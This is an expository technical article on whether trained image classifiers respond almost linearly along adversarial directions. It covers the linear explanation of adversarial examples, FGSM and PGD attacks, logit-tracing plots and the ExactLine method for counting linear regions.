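# Measuring how locally linear trained neural networks are along adversarial directions

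## The linear explanation and what it predicts

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Typically, an attacker shifts each pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had the right answer now gives a wrong one, often with high confidence. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) first reported such inputs for deep neural networks, and more than a decade of work has not removed the weakness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes an ordinarily trained image classifier that labels 94.78% of clean test images correctly and 0% of attacked ones.

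The best-known explanation of adversarial examples came a year after their discovery. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that trained networks respond almost linearly to small changes of input, and that in a linear function of thousands of inputs, many tiny changes add up to a large change in output. Researchers can test this claim by measuring the shape of the function. They did most of this work between 2014 and 2024, nearly all of it on image classifiers. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, still saw no consensus on what causes adversarial examples. They argued that a possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, as Elhage and colleagues had argued in 2022.

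### Logits, loss, gradient and budget

A classifier takes in a list of numbers. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the list has 3,072 entries (32 × 32 pixels × 3 colours), each between 0 and 1. The network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. For example, if a picture of a cat scores 4.1 for "cat" and its next highest score is 3.3 for "dog", the margin is 0.8. The network misclassifies the picture once the margin falls below zero.

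The loss measures how badly the network's probabilities fit the correct label. Here it is the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct class. Training changes the network's weights to lower the loss, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to raise it. This requires the input gradient, which is the derivative of the loss, or of a logit, with respect to each of the 3,072 inputs.

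The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), limits how much a perturbation can change the image. Most work applies this limit to each pixel separately (the max norm), and for CIFAR-10 the most common value is 8/255, or eight of the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image file. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can try every such perturbation, so any published figure is an upper bound that a better attack might lower, as Salvatore and colleagues point out.

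### Why small changes add up

Take a single linear unit with weight vector w, whose activation is w·x. Adding a perturbation η changes the activation by w·η, a sum with one term for each input. To make the sum as large as the budget allows, the attacker sets each entry of η to +ε where the weight is positive and to −ε where it is negative. Every term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, none of them cancel, and the activation grows by ε times the sum of |w|. With n inputs and a mean weight size of m, that is εmn. (The 2014 paper prints the perturbation as sign(w) without the epsilon, evidently a slip, since the growth it goes on to state includes it.)

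Suppose w is the difference between the "cat" weights and the "dog" weights of a linear CIFAR-10 classifier, and the mean absolute value of its entries is 0.01. An image has 3,072 input values, so the perturbation changes the margin between the two classes by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.96. If the classifier favors "cat" by 0.8, subtracting the perturbation lowers the margin to about −0.16, and the classifier predicts "dog". No pixel value moves by more than about 3% of its range.

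Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each sign is chosen by a coin toss and all the weights have size 0.01, the terms mostly cancel and the typical change is about 0.017, which is smaller by a factor of about 55 (the square root of 3,072). Goodfellow and colleagues also found random noise ineffective in training. They trained networks on images with two kinds of random noise of the budget's size, and the networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of attacked images, compared with 89.4% for a network trained without noise.

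The quantity εmn grows with the number of inputs, and the 2014 argument depends on this growth. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the original activation w·x grows as well, so their ratio stays the same. They enlarged handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s at each size. Fooling it on 99% of the test digits took about the same change per pixel at both sizes. They also built two classes of images that no small perturbation can confuse. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier separates the classes perfectly, and an attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach its boundary.

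The enlarged digits are a favourable case for the objection. Their neighbouring pixels carry the same information and the weights line up with the picture, so w·x grows in proportion to n. Where the weights do not line up with the picture, w·x grows only with the square root of n, and the effect of the perturbation grows faster. The black-and-white example is harder to answer. A linear response does not produce adversarial examples by itself, because the sum of |w| must also be large compared with the margin. A network could therefore be perfectly linear within the perturbation budget and have no adversarial examples there, so measuring linearity alone cannot establish what causes the errors.

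### FGSM, PGD and adversarial training

A deep network has no single weight vector, but its loss J has a gradient g at each input x, and for a small perturbation η the loss at x + η is roughly J(x) + g·η. This approximation is called the first-order prediction, or tangent plane. The attacker wants the η that makes g·η largest while no entry exceeds ε in absolute value. The product g·η is a sum with one term per pixel, each term is at most ε|gᵢ|, and η = ε·sign(g) reaches that limit in every term. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) adds this η to the input. If the loss is linear, no other perturbation within the same max-norm limit increases it more.

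FGSM is also exact for logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, because the loss depends on the input only through w·x and changes monotonically with it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to distinguish 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% under FGSM. With more classes, FGSM is not guaranteed to be exact even if every logit is linear, because the softmax makes the loss nonlinear and the strongest competing class can change as the input is perturbed.

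On a deep network, FGSM relies on the linear approximation of the loss staying accurate out to the edge of the perturbation budget. The attack worked well in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where a maxout network (a type built from linear pieces) misclassified 89.4% of attacked digits from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. The budget was 0.25, about eight times the 8/255 now usual for CIFAR-10. The paper justifies this on the ground that MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white. Photographs needed a far smaller budget. In the paper's best-known example, a budget of 0.007 changes the output of the image classifier GoogLeNet from "panda" at 57.7% confidence to "gibbon" at 99.3%.

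"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" treats the success of the fast gradient sign method, which needs little computation, as evidence for linearity. The evidence is loose, because a single step that causes an error shows only that the signs of the gradient were useful out to that distance. The loss may have curved considerably along the way.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) relies less on the linear approximation of the loss. The attacker takes a small sign step, say 2/255, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and steps again, clipping any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value after each step. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) correctly classes PGD as a first-order method, since it uses gradients but no information about curvature. If the loss is exactly linear, the gradient's signs never change, and PGD ends at the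 same point as FGSM's single step. Errors that PGD finds and FGSM misses are therefore a sign that the loss is nonlinear.

Both attacks can also supply training data. In adversarial training, the trainer attacks the current network, trains it on the perturbed inputs with their correct labels, and repeats this as the network changes. Goodfellow and colleagues used single-step adversarial training, giving equal weight to clean and FGSM inputs, and the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021) report in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* that Madry and colleagues showed a few years later that networks trained this way are still vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

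### Three claims that go by the name of linearity

People disagree about the linear explanation largely because they test different claims. Most of the networks in question use ReLU units, which leave positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its input space divides into linear regions, and inside each region the network is exactly one affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The claim that "the network is locally linear" can mean any of the following.

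- Claim (a): the input and its adversarial version lie in the same linear region.
- Claim (b): the gradient stays nearly constant between them.
- Claim (c): the first-order prediction of the output along the path is good enough to find the error.

Claim (a) implies (b), and (b) implies (c), but neither converse holds. If a path crosses a thousand regions whose slopes differ only slightly, (a) fails while (b) holds. An example where (b) fails and (c) holds is a margin that changes by −t + 0.05·(cos 40t − 1) along a path as t goes from 0 to 1. The slope starts at −1 and then swings between −3 and +1, so the gradient is far from constant. Yet extrapolating from the starting slope gives a drop of t, which is never off by more than 0.1.

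A linear prediction can be accurate even when the gradient changes along the path, because the true change in output depends on the average, over the whole path, of the gradient's component along it. Changes that cancel out don't make the prediction less accurate. Neither do changes at right angles to the path, and there can be many of these in 3,072 dimensions. Bubeck and colleagues prove a lemma that bounds the error when the gradient changes little. For a step along the gradient, the relative error of the prediction is at most the largest relative change of the gradient within the step's length, so if the gradient changes by no more than 10%, the prediction is off by no more than 10%.

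Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, took claim (a) to be the fundamental assumption of the 2014 paper. They then conceded that (a) is stronger than the argument needs and that a "reasonably constant" gradient, which is claim (b), would be enough. They tested both. The 2014 paper describes networks that "behave in very linear ways", without committing to either claim. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, paraphrase the idea as a function approximately affine over large regions of input space, which leaves out (a). Claim (c) has its own measures. One, used in *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026), is the squared difference between the correct class's logit under FGSM and a linear prediction of that logit, summed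 over a range of attack strengths.

Measured linearity also depends on which output is tracked. Even if every logit were exactly linear, and so had a constant gradient, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss would still change along the path, because the softmax weights the logits differently as the probabilities shift. Tracking the loss can therefore show curvature that the logits don't have.

### Three distance scales

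How linear a network looks depends on how far the input moves. Bubeck and colleagues distinguish three scales of perturbation for inputs with d entries of typical size 1, which have length about √d. A microscopic perturbation is much shorter than 1, a mesoscopic one may be longer but is still much shorter than √d, and a macroscopic one is comparable in length to the input. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) describes the same scales by how the network behaves at each. At the microscopic scale, no ReLU unit switches on or off, so the network is exactly linear. At the macroscopic scale, the network is highly nonlinear and its decision boundaries are complicated. The mesoscopic scale is the typical distance from an input to its nearest adversarial example.

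A ReLU network is linear over short enough distances by construction, and a network that was linear across all of image space would be no better than a linear classifier. The dispute is about intermediate distances, where adversarial examples are found. For CIFAR-10, a perturbation that moves all 3,072 entries by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.74, while an image with pixel values around 0.5 has a length of about 28. Rescaling both so that the image has length √3,072, or about 55, gives the perturbation a length of about 3.5, which is well above 1 and well below 55.

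Bubeck and colleagues call a function essentially linear at this scale if the change in its gradient, divided by the gradient's size, shrinks towards zero as d grows. They proved that random two-layer networks have this property. A trained network has one fixed d, so measuring it cannot confirm or refute a claim about a limit. The measurement gives a ratio, perhaps 0.2 or 2, and one has to judge whether it is small enough for the purpose. Melamed and colleagues hold that trained networks are "almost linear" at the mesoscopic scale, but grant that the success of multi-step attacks shows that standard networks are not entirely linear there.

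### The rival view

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial examples arise because a network's output is a highly nonlinear function of its input. They described these examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever hit, and suggested that the pockets might be dense, like the rational numbers among the reals. Tanay and Griffin illustrate the analogy with a rule that classifies numbers as positive or negative but gives the wrong answer for every rational number. The rule is almost never wrong on randomly drawn real numbers, yet every real number has errors arbitrarily close to it. Szegedy and colleagues offered dense pockets only as a possible explanation and said that they lacked a deep understanding of the matter.

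The results in "Intriguing properties of neural networks" already fit poorly with the idea that nonlinearity makes networks fragile. The paper also reports attacks on plain linear classifiers trained on MNIST. The least regularized one needed an average distortion of 0.062 to misclassify every training digit. Two ordinary networks with hidden layers needed 0.058 and 0.065, so a model with linear logits was about as fragile as they were.

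*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) also argues from transfer, the fact that an example made for one network often fools another. Networks that resemble the linear classifier for the same data have a reason to make the same mistakes, whereas highly nonlinear networks with spare capacity have no obvious reason to fail at the same points, let alone in the same way. When a maxout network and a linear softmax classifier both failed on an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. For the maxout network and a radial basis function network, which is much less linear, the figure was 54.3%. The comparison supports a shared linear component, though the paper acknowledges that this leaves some of the mistakes unexplained.

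The two views predict different measurements on a network. Two of the tests involve gradient masking and linearization error. Gradient masking occurs when gradients no longer lead to adversarial examples, even though such examples still exist. Linearization error is the largest gap, within the perturbation budget, between the true loss and its first-order prediction.

| Test | If the response is nearly linear | If extreme nonlinearity is to blame | Bears on |
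|---|---|---|---|
| Trace the logits along the FGSM direction | Nearly straight lines; errors fill one unbroken stretch | Bends and jumps; errors sit in scattered pockets | (c) |
| Count linear regions and follow the gradient | Few regions, or many with almost the same slope | Many regions with very different slopes | (a), (b) |
| Compare FGSM with PGD | Both find nearly the same errors | PGD finds many errors that FGSM misses | (c) |
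| Look for gradient masking | A network that withstands FGSM withstands PGD too | A network can withstand FGSM and fail under PGD | (c) |
| Measure curvature and linearization error | Both are small beside the first-order change | At least one rivals the first-order change | (b), (c) |
| Train the network to be more linear | No protection, unless the gradient also shrinks | Fewer adversarial examples | Cause of the errors |

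The 2014 paper's own plot of the logits fits the linear explanation, with errors filling unbroken ranges of ε. The last row of the table is the least clear-cut test. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a tension between networks that are easy to train because they are linear and networks that resist attack through nonlinear effects, which suggests that a straighter network should be easier to attack. Their formula does not require this, because a linear loss increases by ε times the sum of |g|, which is very little when the gradient is small.

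The same confusion appears in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026), which takes a larger drop in accuracy under FGSM to mean that a network is more linear. But the drop also depends on the size of the gradient and on the margin. If a linear classifier is retrained so that its margins grow relative to its weights, the drop shrinks even though the classifier is still linear. Scaling alone doesn't have this effect, because halving every weight and the bias also halves the margins and leaves the drop unchanged.

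## Tracing the logits along a perturbation path

The most direct way to test the linear explanation is to move an image step by step along an attack direction and record the logits. If the network responds almost linearly, every logit follows a nearly straight line out to the edge of the perturbation budget, and its slope at the clean image is enough to estimate its value at that edge. The test takes about a hundred evaluations of the network per image. The results are easy to misread, because the direction, the plotted range, the handling of pixel limits and the choice of output can each straighten or bend the curves.

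### How to make the plot

A researcher starts with a budget ε and an image x that the network classifies correctly, and then does the following.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at x and choose a direction u. For FGSM, u is the sign of the gradient. For a budget on Euclidean length, u is the gradient divided by its length. To study a multi-step attack, run PGD and use the straight line from x to the point where it ends.
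2. Draw a random direction of the same size, such as a vector of coin-toss signs, as a control.
3. Evaluate all the logits at x + tεu as t goes from 0 to 1 in, say, 100 equal steps.
4. Compute each logit's slope at t = 0, which is ε times the product of that logit's own gradient with u, and draw the tangent line.
5. Repeat this for a random sample of test images and summarise the gaps between the curves and their tangents.

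A natural summary is the largest gap between the tangent and the true margin along the path, divided by the true change in margin. Suppose an image's margin starts at 3.0, and at the edge of the budget the tangent reaches −2.0 while the true margin reaches −0.5. If the gap is largest at the edge, it is 1.5, or 43% of the true change of 3.5. The tangent still correctly predicts that the image is misclassified, since both values are below zero. Whether the network counts as "nearly linear" therefore depends on whether one cares about the size of the change or only about the misclassification, so it is worth reporting both, with the median and the worst tenth of images. Summing the squared gaps over a range of attack strengths is less useful because the sum grows with the scale of the logits, which makes comparisons unfair between networks whose logits differ in size.

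The margin can also have a kink where no logit does, if a different class becomes the runner-up partway along the path. Plotting every logit, or the difference between one fixed pair, avoids this.

These plots mainly test claim (c), that the first-order prediction along the path is good enough to find the error. They can't support claim (a), that the image and its adversarial version share a linear region, although a visible kink refutes it. A ReLU network's logits are piecewise linear along a straight line, and a thousand pieces with almost equal slopes look like one. A large change in slope also refutes claim (b), that the gradient is nearly constant, because the slope of a logit's curve is the component of its gradient along the path. A constant slope supports (b) only weakly, since the gradient could still change in the other 3,071 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

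### Why the plot needs a random control

Random signs had about 55 times less effect than the attack on a linear classifier whose weights all have the same size. The factor is the same when the d entries of the gradient vary like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The slope along the gradient's sign direction is then about 0.80dσ, because the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is 0.80. Along a random sign direction, the slope is a normal variable with standard deviation σ√d, so its mean absolute value is 0.80σ√d. The ratio between the two slopes is √d, or about 55 when d is 3,072.

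If the sign direction lowers a margin by 8, a typical random direction changes it by only about 0.14, up or down. According to lecture notes from MIT, random noise also causes errors only a small fraction of the time, unlike the FGSM direction. If a random control moved the logits as much as the attack did, that would suggest the network is fragile in every direction, and the argument about many small aligned changes would not be needed.

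The control also guards against mistaking flatness for linearity. A network can look very linear in random directions simply because its margin barely changes there. If curvature added 0.1 to the change in margin at the edge of the budget, whichever direction the image moved in, it would account for about 1% of the change on the attack path and about 70% on the random path. The random path's curve would still look straight, because 0.1 is hardly visible on an axis that has to fit a drop of 8.

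Choosing between the gradient and its sign matters less. If the gradient's entries are normally distributed, the slope of the loss along the sign direction is 80% of the slope along the gradient direction, with both directions scaled to the same Euclidean length. The figure is lower if the gradient is concentrated in a few pixels, because the sign direction changes every pixel by the same amount, including those that hardly affect the loss.

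### Clipping, range and the choice of example

Pixel values have a valid range, so an attack cannot darken a pixel that is already black, and most attack code can clip the perturbed image back to that range. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) lists clipping as an option for FGSM in this widely used library, so two papers that both report "FGSM" may describe different paths.

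Clipping pixels to their valid range can make even a perfectly linear classifier's logits curve along the path. With a budget of 8/255, or 0.031, a pixel of value 0.01 that the attack darkens reaches zero about a third of the way along and stays there. As more pixels reach their limits, the logits change more slowly, so the plot shows curvature that comes from clipping rather than from the network. On MNIST, where nearly every pixel is black or white, clipping acts from the first step. If the attack pushes half of the pixels past their limits, and those pixels have weights of typical size, a linear classifier's logits still follow a straight line, but with half the slope of the unclipped tangent. The remedy is to clip the endpoint first, draw a straight line to it from the clean image, and compute the tangent along that line.

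The plotted range matters just as much, because a curve that is nearly straight within the perturbation budget can bend sharply outside it. Jetley and Lord (2018) labelled the classes a CIFAR-10 network predicts along several directions, on an axis from −1,000 to 1,000. The predicted class changes from frog to bird and back to frog along one direction, and from bird to frog, ship, frog and bird again along another. Along a third direction, it is truck throughout.

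The frog class loses the lead and later regains it, which proves that the logits are not all linear along the path. If they were, each class would lead on at most one unbroken interval, because the points where one straight line lies above another form a half-line, and the intersection of half-lines is an interval. This proof applies only at the scale of the plot. The same network might be nearly linear within a perturbation budget that covers a small part of the axis, so it helps to mark the budget there.

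Showing a single example is the weakest practice, because it establishes only that straight logits occur. If only 5% of the 10,000 images in a test set had them, there would still be 500 straight plots to choose from. Estimating how common they are requires a random sample.

### Why the loss can bend when the logits do not

Many papers plot the loss because the attacker tries to increase it. With two classes and a margin m, the cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e^−m). This function is almost flat when m is large and positive, curves near m = 0, and is nearly linear with slope −1 when m is large and negative.

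If two logits are perfectly linear along the path, the margin between them might fall from 6 to −2. At the clean image, the loss is 0.0025 and its slope with respect to the margin is −0.0025. Extrapolating linearly over the drop of 8 adds 0.020, for a predicted loss of 0.022. The true loss at the end of the path is 2.13, nearly a hundred times the prediction.

| Share of the path | Margin | True loss | Tangent to the loss |
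|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.012 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.017 |
| 1 | −2 | 2.127 | 0.022 |

All of this curvature comes from the softmax. A researcher who measured only the loss would conclude that the network is strongly nonlinear, even though a tangent to the margin gives the exact point where the classifier fails.

The loss can also rise in a straight line while the logits bend sharply. Suppose the loss rises linearly from 0.0025 to 2.13 as the margin falls from 6 to −2. Halfway along the path, the loss is 1.06, which corresponds to a margin of −0.64. The margin therefore falls by 6.64 in the first half of the path and by only 1.36 in the second.

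Probabilities are no better, because they saturate. In the two-class case, logit margins of 10 and 20 both give a probability above 0.9999. *How the Softmax Output is Misleading for Evaluating the Strength of Adversarial Examples* (2018) argues that softmax outputs are a poor measure of an adversarial example's strength, and tests this on three ImageNet classifiers (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50) by comparing the outputs with how well the examples transfer to other networks. Logits are the better choice for testing the network's own linearity. The loss is still needed to assess how well a gradient attack on it will work, since the loss's curvature affects the attack wherever that curvature comes from.

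### The plots of 2014 and 2016

Goodfellow and colleagues plotted the ten logits of an ordinary maxout network for one MNIST image, a 4, as ε varied from negative to positive values along the FGSM direction. They called the curves "conspicuously piecewise linear". The network classified the digit correctly only in a thin band of ε values, and its wrong predictions were stable over wide ranges.

A maxout network is piecewise linear along every straight line by construction, even if it has thousands of tiny pockets of error, so piecewise linearity alone doesn't support the linear explanation. The stronger evidence is that the linear pieces are long enough to see and the errors fill unbroken ranges. However, the slope changes visibly between pieces, and the paper doesn't report how far the logits stray from their tangents at the clean image. Only part of the plot concerns small perturbations,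 because it extends to what the paper calls rubbish inputs, which a person would not assign to any class.

The plot does not rule out the dense pockets of adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013, because a hundred evenly spaced samples would probably miss pockets that took up almost no volume. But it shows that pockets aren't needed to explain adversarial examples, since moving in a single direction produces errors across whole intervals. This is enough to answer the claim that adversarial examples occur only at rare and precise locations.

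Warde-Farley and Goodfellow extended the plot to two dimensions in *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks* (2016). Their "church window" plots colour a small square of input space around an image by the class the network predicts. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, reproduce a set of these plots for a convolutional network and randomly selected CIFAR-10 images. One axis of each square is the FGSM direction, the other is a random direction perpendicular to it, and both run from −ε to ε. White marks the class the network assigns to the clean image, and other shades mark other classes.

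One axis of the square is a random direction, which serves as a control. If the margin were linear and its slope along the FGSM axis were 55 times its slope along the random axis, the boundary of the white area would be a straight line tilted by about one degree from the perpendicular to the FGSM axis. The network would misclassify the image after a certain distance along the attack direction, almost regardless of how far the image moved in the random one. Pal and Vidal conclude from the plots that the boundary is approximately linear at this scale. Because they selected the images at random, the plots are better evidence than a single digit image.

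A boundary can be straight even when the logits are not, though. Suppose the margin is 6 − 8t³ along the FGSM axis and doesn't change along the random axis. The boundary is then a straight line at t ≈ 0.91, but the margin's slope at the clean image is zero, so a linear extrapolation from there would never reach a boundary. A church window plot shows only where the leading class changes, so it can reveal pockets or ragged borders but not whether claim (c) holds.

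Pal and Vidal use the plots to justify their theory's assumption that the boundary is flat near each data point. They argue that the places where a ReLU network's boundary folds form a set of measure zero, so data points should rarely lie very close to them. The folds do have measure zero, but the assumption requires every point to be at least 2ε away from a fold, and the set of points within 2ε of some fold can be large in high dimensions.

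For a sharper test of their own, they trained a four-layer convolutional network to distinguish 0s from 1s on MNIST and attacked it with perturbations of limited Euclidean norm. They computed accuracy on the same perturbations twice, once with the true network and once with its tangent (linear) approximation at each clean image.

| Perturbation | Accuracy of the true network | Accuracy according to the tangent |
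|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| One gradient step | 63.0% | 48.3% |
| PGD, ten steps | 47.7% | 85.6% |

The tangent overstates the damage from the one-step attack by about 15 percentage points and understates the damage from PGD by 38 points, missing most of the errors. Part of this pattern follows from how the attacks choose their perturbations. The one-step attack picks the perturbation that does the most damage under the tangent approximation, whereas PGD seeks the one that does the most damage to the true network. On any function that isn't exactly linear, one would therefore expect the tangent to overstate the damage from a one-step perturbation and understate the damage from a PGD perturbation. Still, a gap of 38 points is large for a task as easy as telling 0s from 1s, and plotting the logits along a straight line in the gradient direction shows little about the path to PGD's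 endpoint. Claim (c) needs to be checked along both paths.

### Predicting where the logits cross

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, derived a formula from the tangent lines for how far an attacker must move an image. They used a Euclidean variant of FGSM, which moves the image a distance ε in the direction of the loss gradient.

By the chain rule, the loss gradient is Jδ. Here J is a matrix whose columns are the gradients of the logits, and δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit. For the cross-entropy, δ is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted from the entry for the correct class. The attack direction is Jδ divided by its length, and the rate at which logit j changes along it is

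Γⱼ = (gradient of logit j) · Jδ / ‖Jδ‖.

Now number the logits h₁, h₂ and so on from largest to smallest, with the correct class first. Logit j trails by h₁ − hⱼ and catches up at the rate Γⱼ − Γ₁, so the tangent lines cross at

ε̂ⱼ = (h₁ − hⱼ) / (Γⱼ − Γ₁).

The predicted crossing point is the smallest positive ε̂ⱼ over the other classes. Replacing Jδ / ‖Jδ‖ with sign(Jδ) adapts the formula to the max norm.

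For example, let three logits be 4, 2 and 1, and let their gradients be at right angles, each of length 2. The softmax probabilities are 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so δ is (−0.156, 0.114, 0.042), with length 0.198. With these gradients, Γ is 2δ/0.198, or (−1.58, 1.15, 0.42). The runner-up trails by 2 and gains 2.73 on the leader per unit of distance, so it catches up at 0.73. The third class trails by 3 and gains 2.00 per unit, so it would need a distance of 1.50. The formula therefore predicts an error at 0.73, where the top two logits are both about 2.84. If the traced logits actually crossed at 0.85, the prediction would be 14% too short.

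Cubuk and colleagues first compared the tangents with the true logits for a single training example. The two agreed very closely at small ε, and the top two logits crossed near the predicted point. They then computed the predicted and true crossing points for every image in the MNIST test set and plotted one against the other. The points lay close to the line of perfect agreement when the true crossing distance was small and scattered more as it grew.

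Testing every image avoids relying on a hand-picked example. But any smooth function stays close to its tangent at small enough distances, so good agreement there doesn't show that the network is linear at the scale of the budget. That depends on how the distance at which the agreement breaks down compares with a typical budget. The paper plots the scatter but doesn't quantify the error, so it supports claim (c) for the most fragile images and leaves open how accurate the tangent is for the rest.

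Cubuk and colleagues then simplified the formula by keeping only the runner-up class, which was the first to overtake in more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with ε below 50 (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255). They also replaced each image's rates Γ with averages over the dataset, so only the gap between the top two logits varied from image to image. The predictions still correlated strongly with the true crossing points. They concluded that adversarial errors arise mainly because networks give many images only a small gap between the top two logits, and presented this as an alternative to explanations based on excessive linearity or high dimension. They used this explanation to derive a power law for attack success at small ε.

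The crossing distance is the logit gap divided by the rate at which it closes. Small gaps explain which images a given network misclassifies first, but not why an ordinary network misclassifies typical images under imperceptible perturbations. In *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) compared two versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The standard version correctly classified 94.5% of clean images and 0% of attacked ones, while the adversarially trained version correctly classified 74.0% and 41.5%. Yet the gap between the two largest logits was smaller on average in the adversarially trained network, where few gaps exceeded five and many were close to zero.

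The standard network had larger gaps but was less robust, so its logits must change much faster under attack to close those gaps within the same perturbation budget. Within the robust network, a large gap was a strong sign that an image would withstand attack, as the formula implies if the rates vary little from image to image. Seguin and colleagues did not measure the rates, so this explanation is an inference. Still, it shows why a logit plot should report the starting margin and the slope separately.

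### Robust networks on larger images

Results on MNIST are a poor guide to how networks behave on photographs, and most early logit plots concern standard networks. In 2024, Melamed and colleagues tested robust networks for CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 and 4/255. For each example image, they took 100 equal steps along an adversarial direction and plotted the true logits along with the straight lines given by the tangent at the clean image. The true curves were not exactly straight but closely resembled the lines, which they took as evidence that networks are almost linear at the distances where adversarial examples lie.

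The evidence consists of plots. The paper doesn't report an average error in the logits over a test set, though it does average the change of the gradient, which is a different measurement. The networks had also already been trained to withstand attack, and such training may itself make the response more linear. The plots therefore support claim (c) for the images shown, but don't establish it for standard networks.

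In the same paper, Melamed and colleagues also looked at images that withstood AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks for measuring robustness, but were fooled when their own attack targeted a different class. In one ImageNet example, the successful target was the class with the 52nd-highest logit, and the logits on the way to that adversarial example bend visibly more than in the other plots. The authors conjecture that the network is less linear in directions where adversarial examples are hard to find, and leave the question to future research.

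Images of this kind are rare. On the 5,000 ImageNet images in the benchmark, the two attacks differed by between one and three images for each network. But the conjecture could matter for a much larger group. One of the ImageNet networks classifies 79.18% of clean images correctly and 59.84% under attack, so the attack succeeds on only about a quarter of the images that the network gets right. The remaining three-quarters have no known adversarial example within the budget, so there is no endpoint for a path. If curvature helps protect these images, plots that run from an image to its adversarial example leave out the most curved cases and make the network look more linear than it is.

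The bend could also result from how the attack selects its endpoint. A multi-step attack adjusts its perturbation using the true logits, and raising a class from 52nd place to first may require exploiting curvature that a plain gradient step would never encounter. Tracing the logits along the FGSM direction for the same images would help separate the two explanations. If the logits also bend in that direction, the network is curved around those images, but if they stay straight, the bend is specific to the path the attack found.

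## Counting linear regions and tracking the gradient along the path

For a ReLU network, a researcher can run a more exact test than a logit plot by computing every point on a line where one of the network's units switches on or off, and the full gradient between those points. This tests claim (a), that an image and its adversarial version share a linear region, and claim (b), that the gradient stays nearly constant between the two images.

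Sotoudeh and Thakur ran this test in 2019 and concluded that the fundamental assumption of the linear explanation is false. Their counts refute claim (a) for the networks they tested, but their evidence against claim (b) is weaker than it looks. They did not test claim (c), that the first-order prediction along the path is good enough to find the error.

### How ExactLine cuts a line into pieces

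The ExactLine algorithm takes a network and two inputs, such as a photograph and its FGSM version. It works along the straight line between them, with t running from 0 at one end to 1 at the other.

1. Pass both ends of the line through the first layer's weights. Each unit's input then changes linearly with t, from a value q to a value r.
2. Wherever q and r have opposite signs, the unit switches at t = q/(q − r). Cut the line there.
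3. Within each piece, no first-layer unit switches, so the layer's outputs are linear in t. Treat each piece as a new line and repeat the first two steps for the next layer.
4. After the last layer, compute the gradient once in each piece, for instance at the midpoint. It is the same everywhere else in the piece.

Max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each small window, need a cut wherever a different entry becomes the largest.

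Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the method with a toy loan model that has two ReLU units. One unit receives −1.7 × age + income + 3, and the other receives 2 × age − 1.3 × income + 3, with income in thousands of dollars. The line runs from a 20-year-old who earns $30,000 to a 30-year-old who earns $50,000. The first unit's input rises from −1 to 2, so the unit switches on one third of the way along the line. The second unit's input falls from 4 to −2, so it switches off two thirds of the way along. These two points divide the line into three pieces.

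Adding a second layer shows why the algorithm has to work piece by piece. Suppose another ReLU unit receives the sum of the two outputs minus 1.5. Its input is 2.5, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 at t = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so it switches off at t = 1/2 and on again at t = 5/6. A first-layer unit can switch only once along a line, but this unit switches twice because its input already bends. The path now has four cuts and five pieces. If the new unit is the network's only output, the cut at 2/3 is redundant, since the output is zero on both sides of it. Redundant cuts are easy to remove, and the paper reports that they are uncommon in real networks.

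For a network with l ReLU layers of d units each, the number of pieces grows at most in proportion to d^l. In practice it is far smaller, because most units never switch along a given line. The algorithm often took seconds on networks with more than 60,000 units, but more than an hour on large ImageNet networks, mainly because of their max-pooling layers. The accompanying code library, 95616ARG's *SyReNN*, also enumerates the linear regions on two-dimensional slices of input space.

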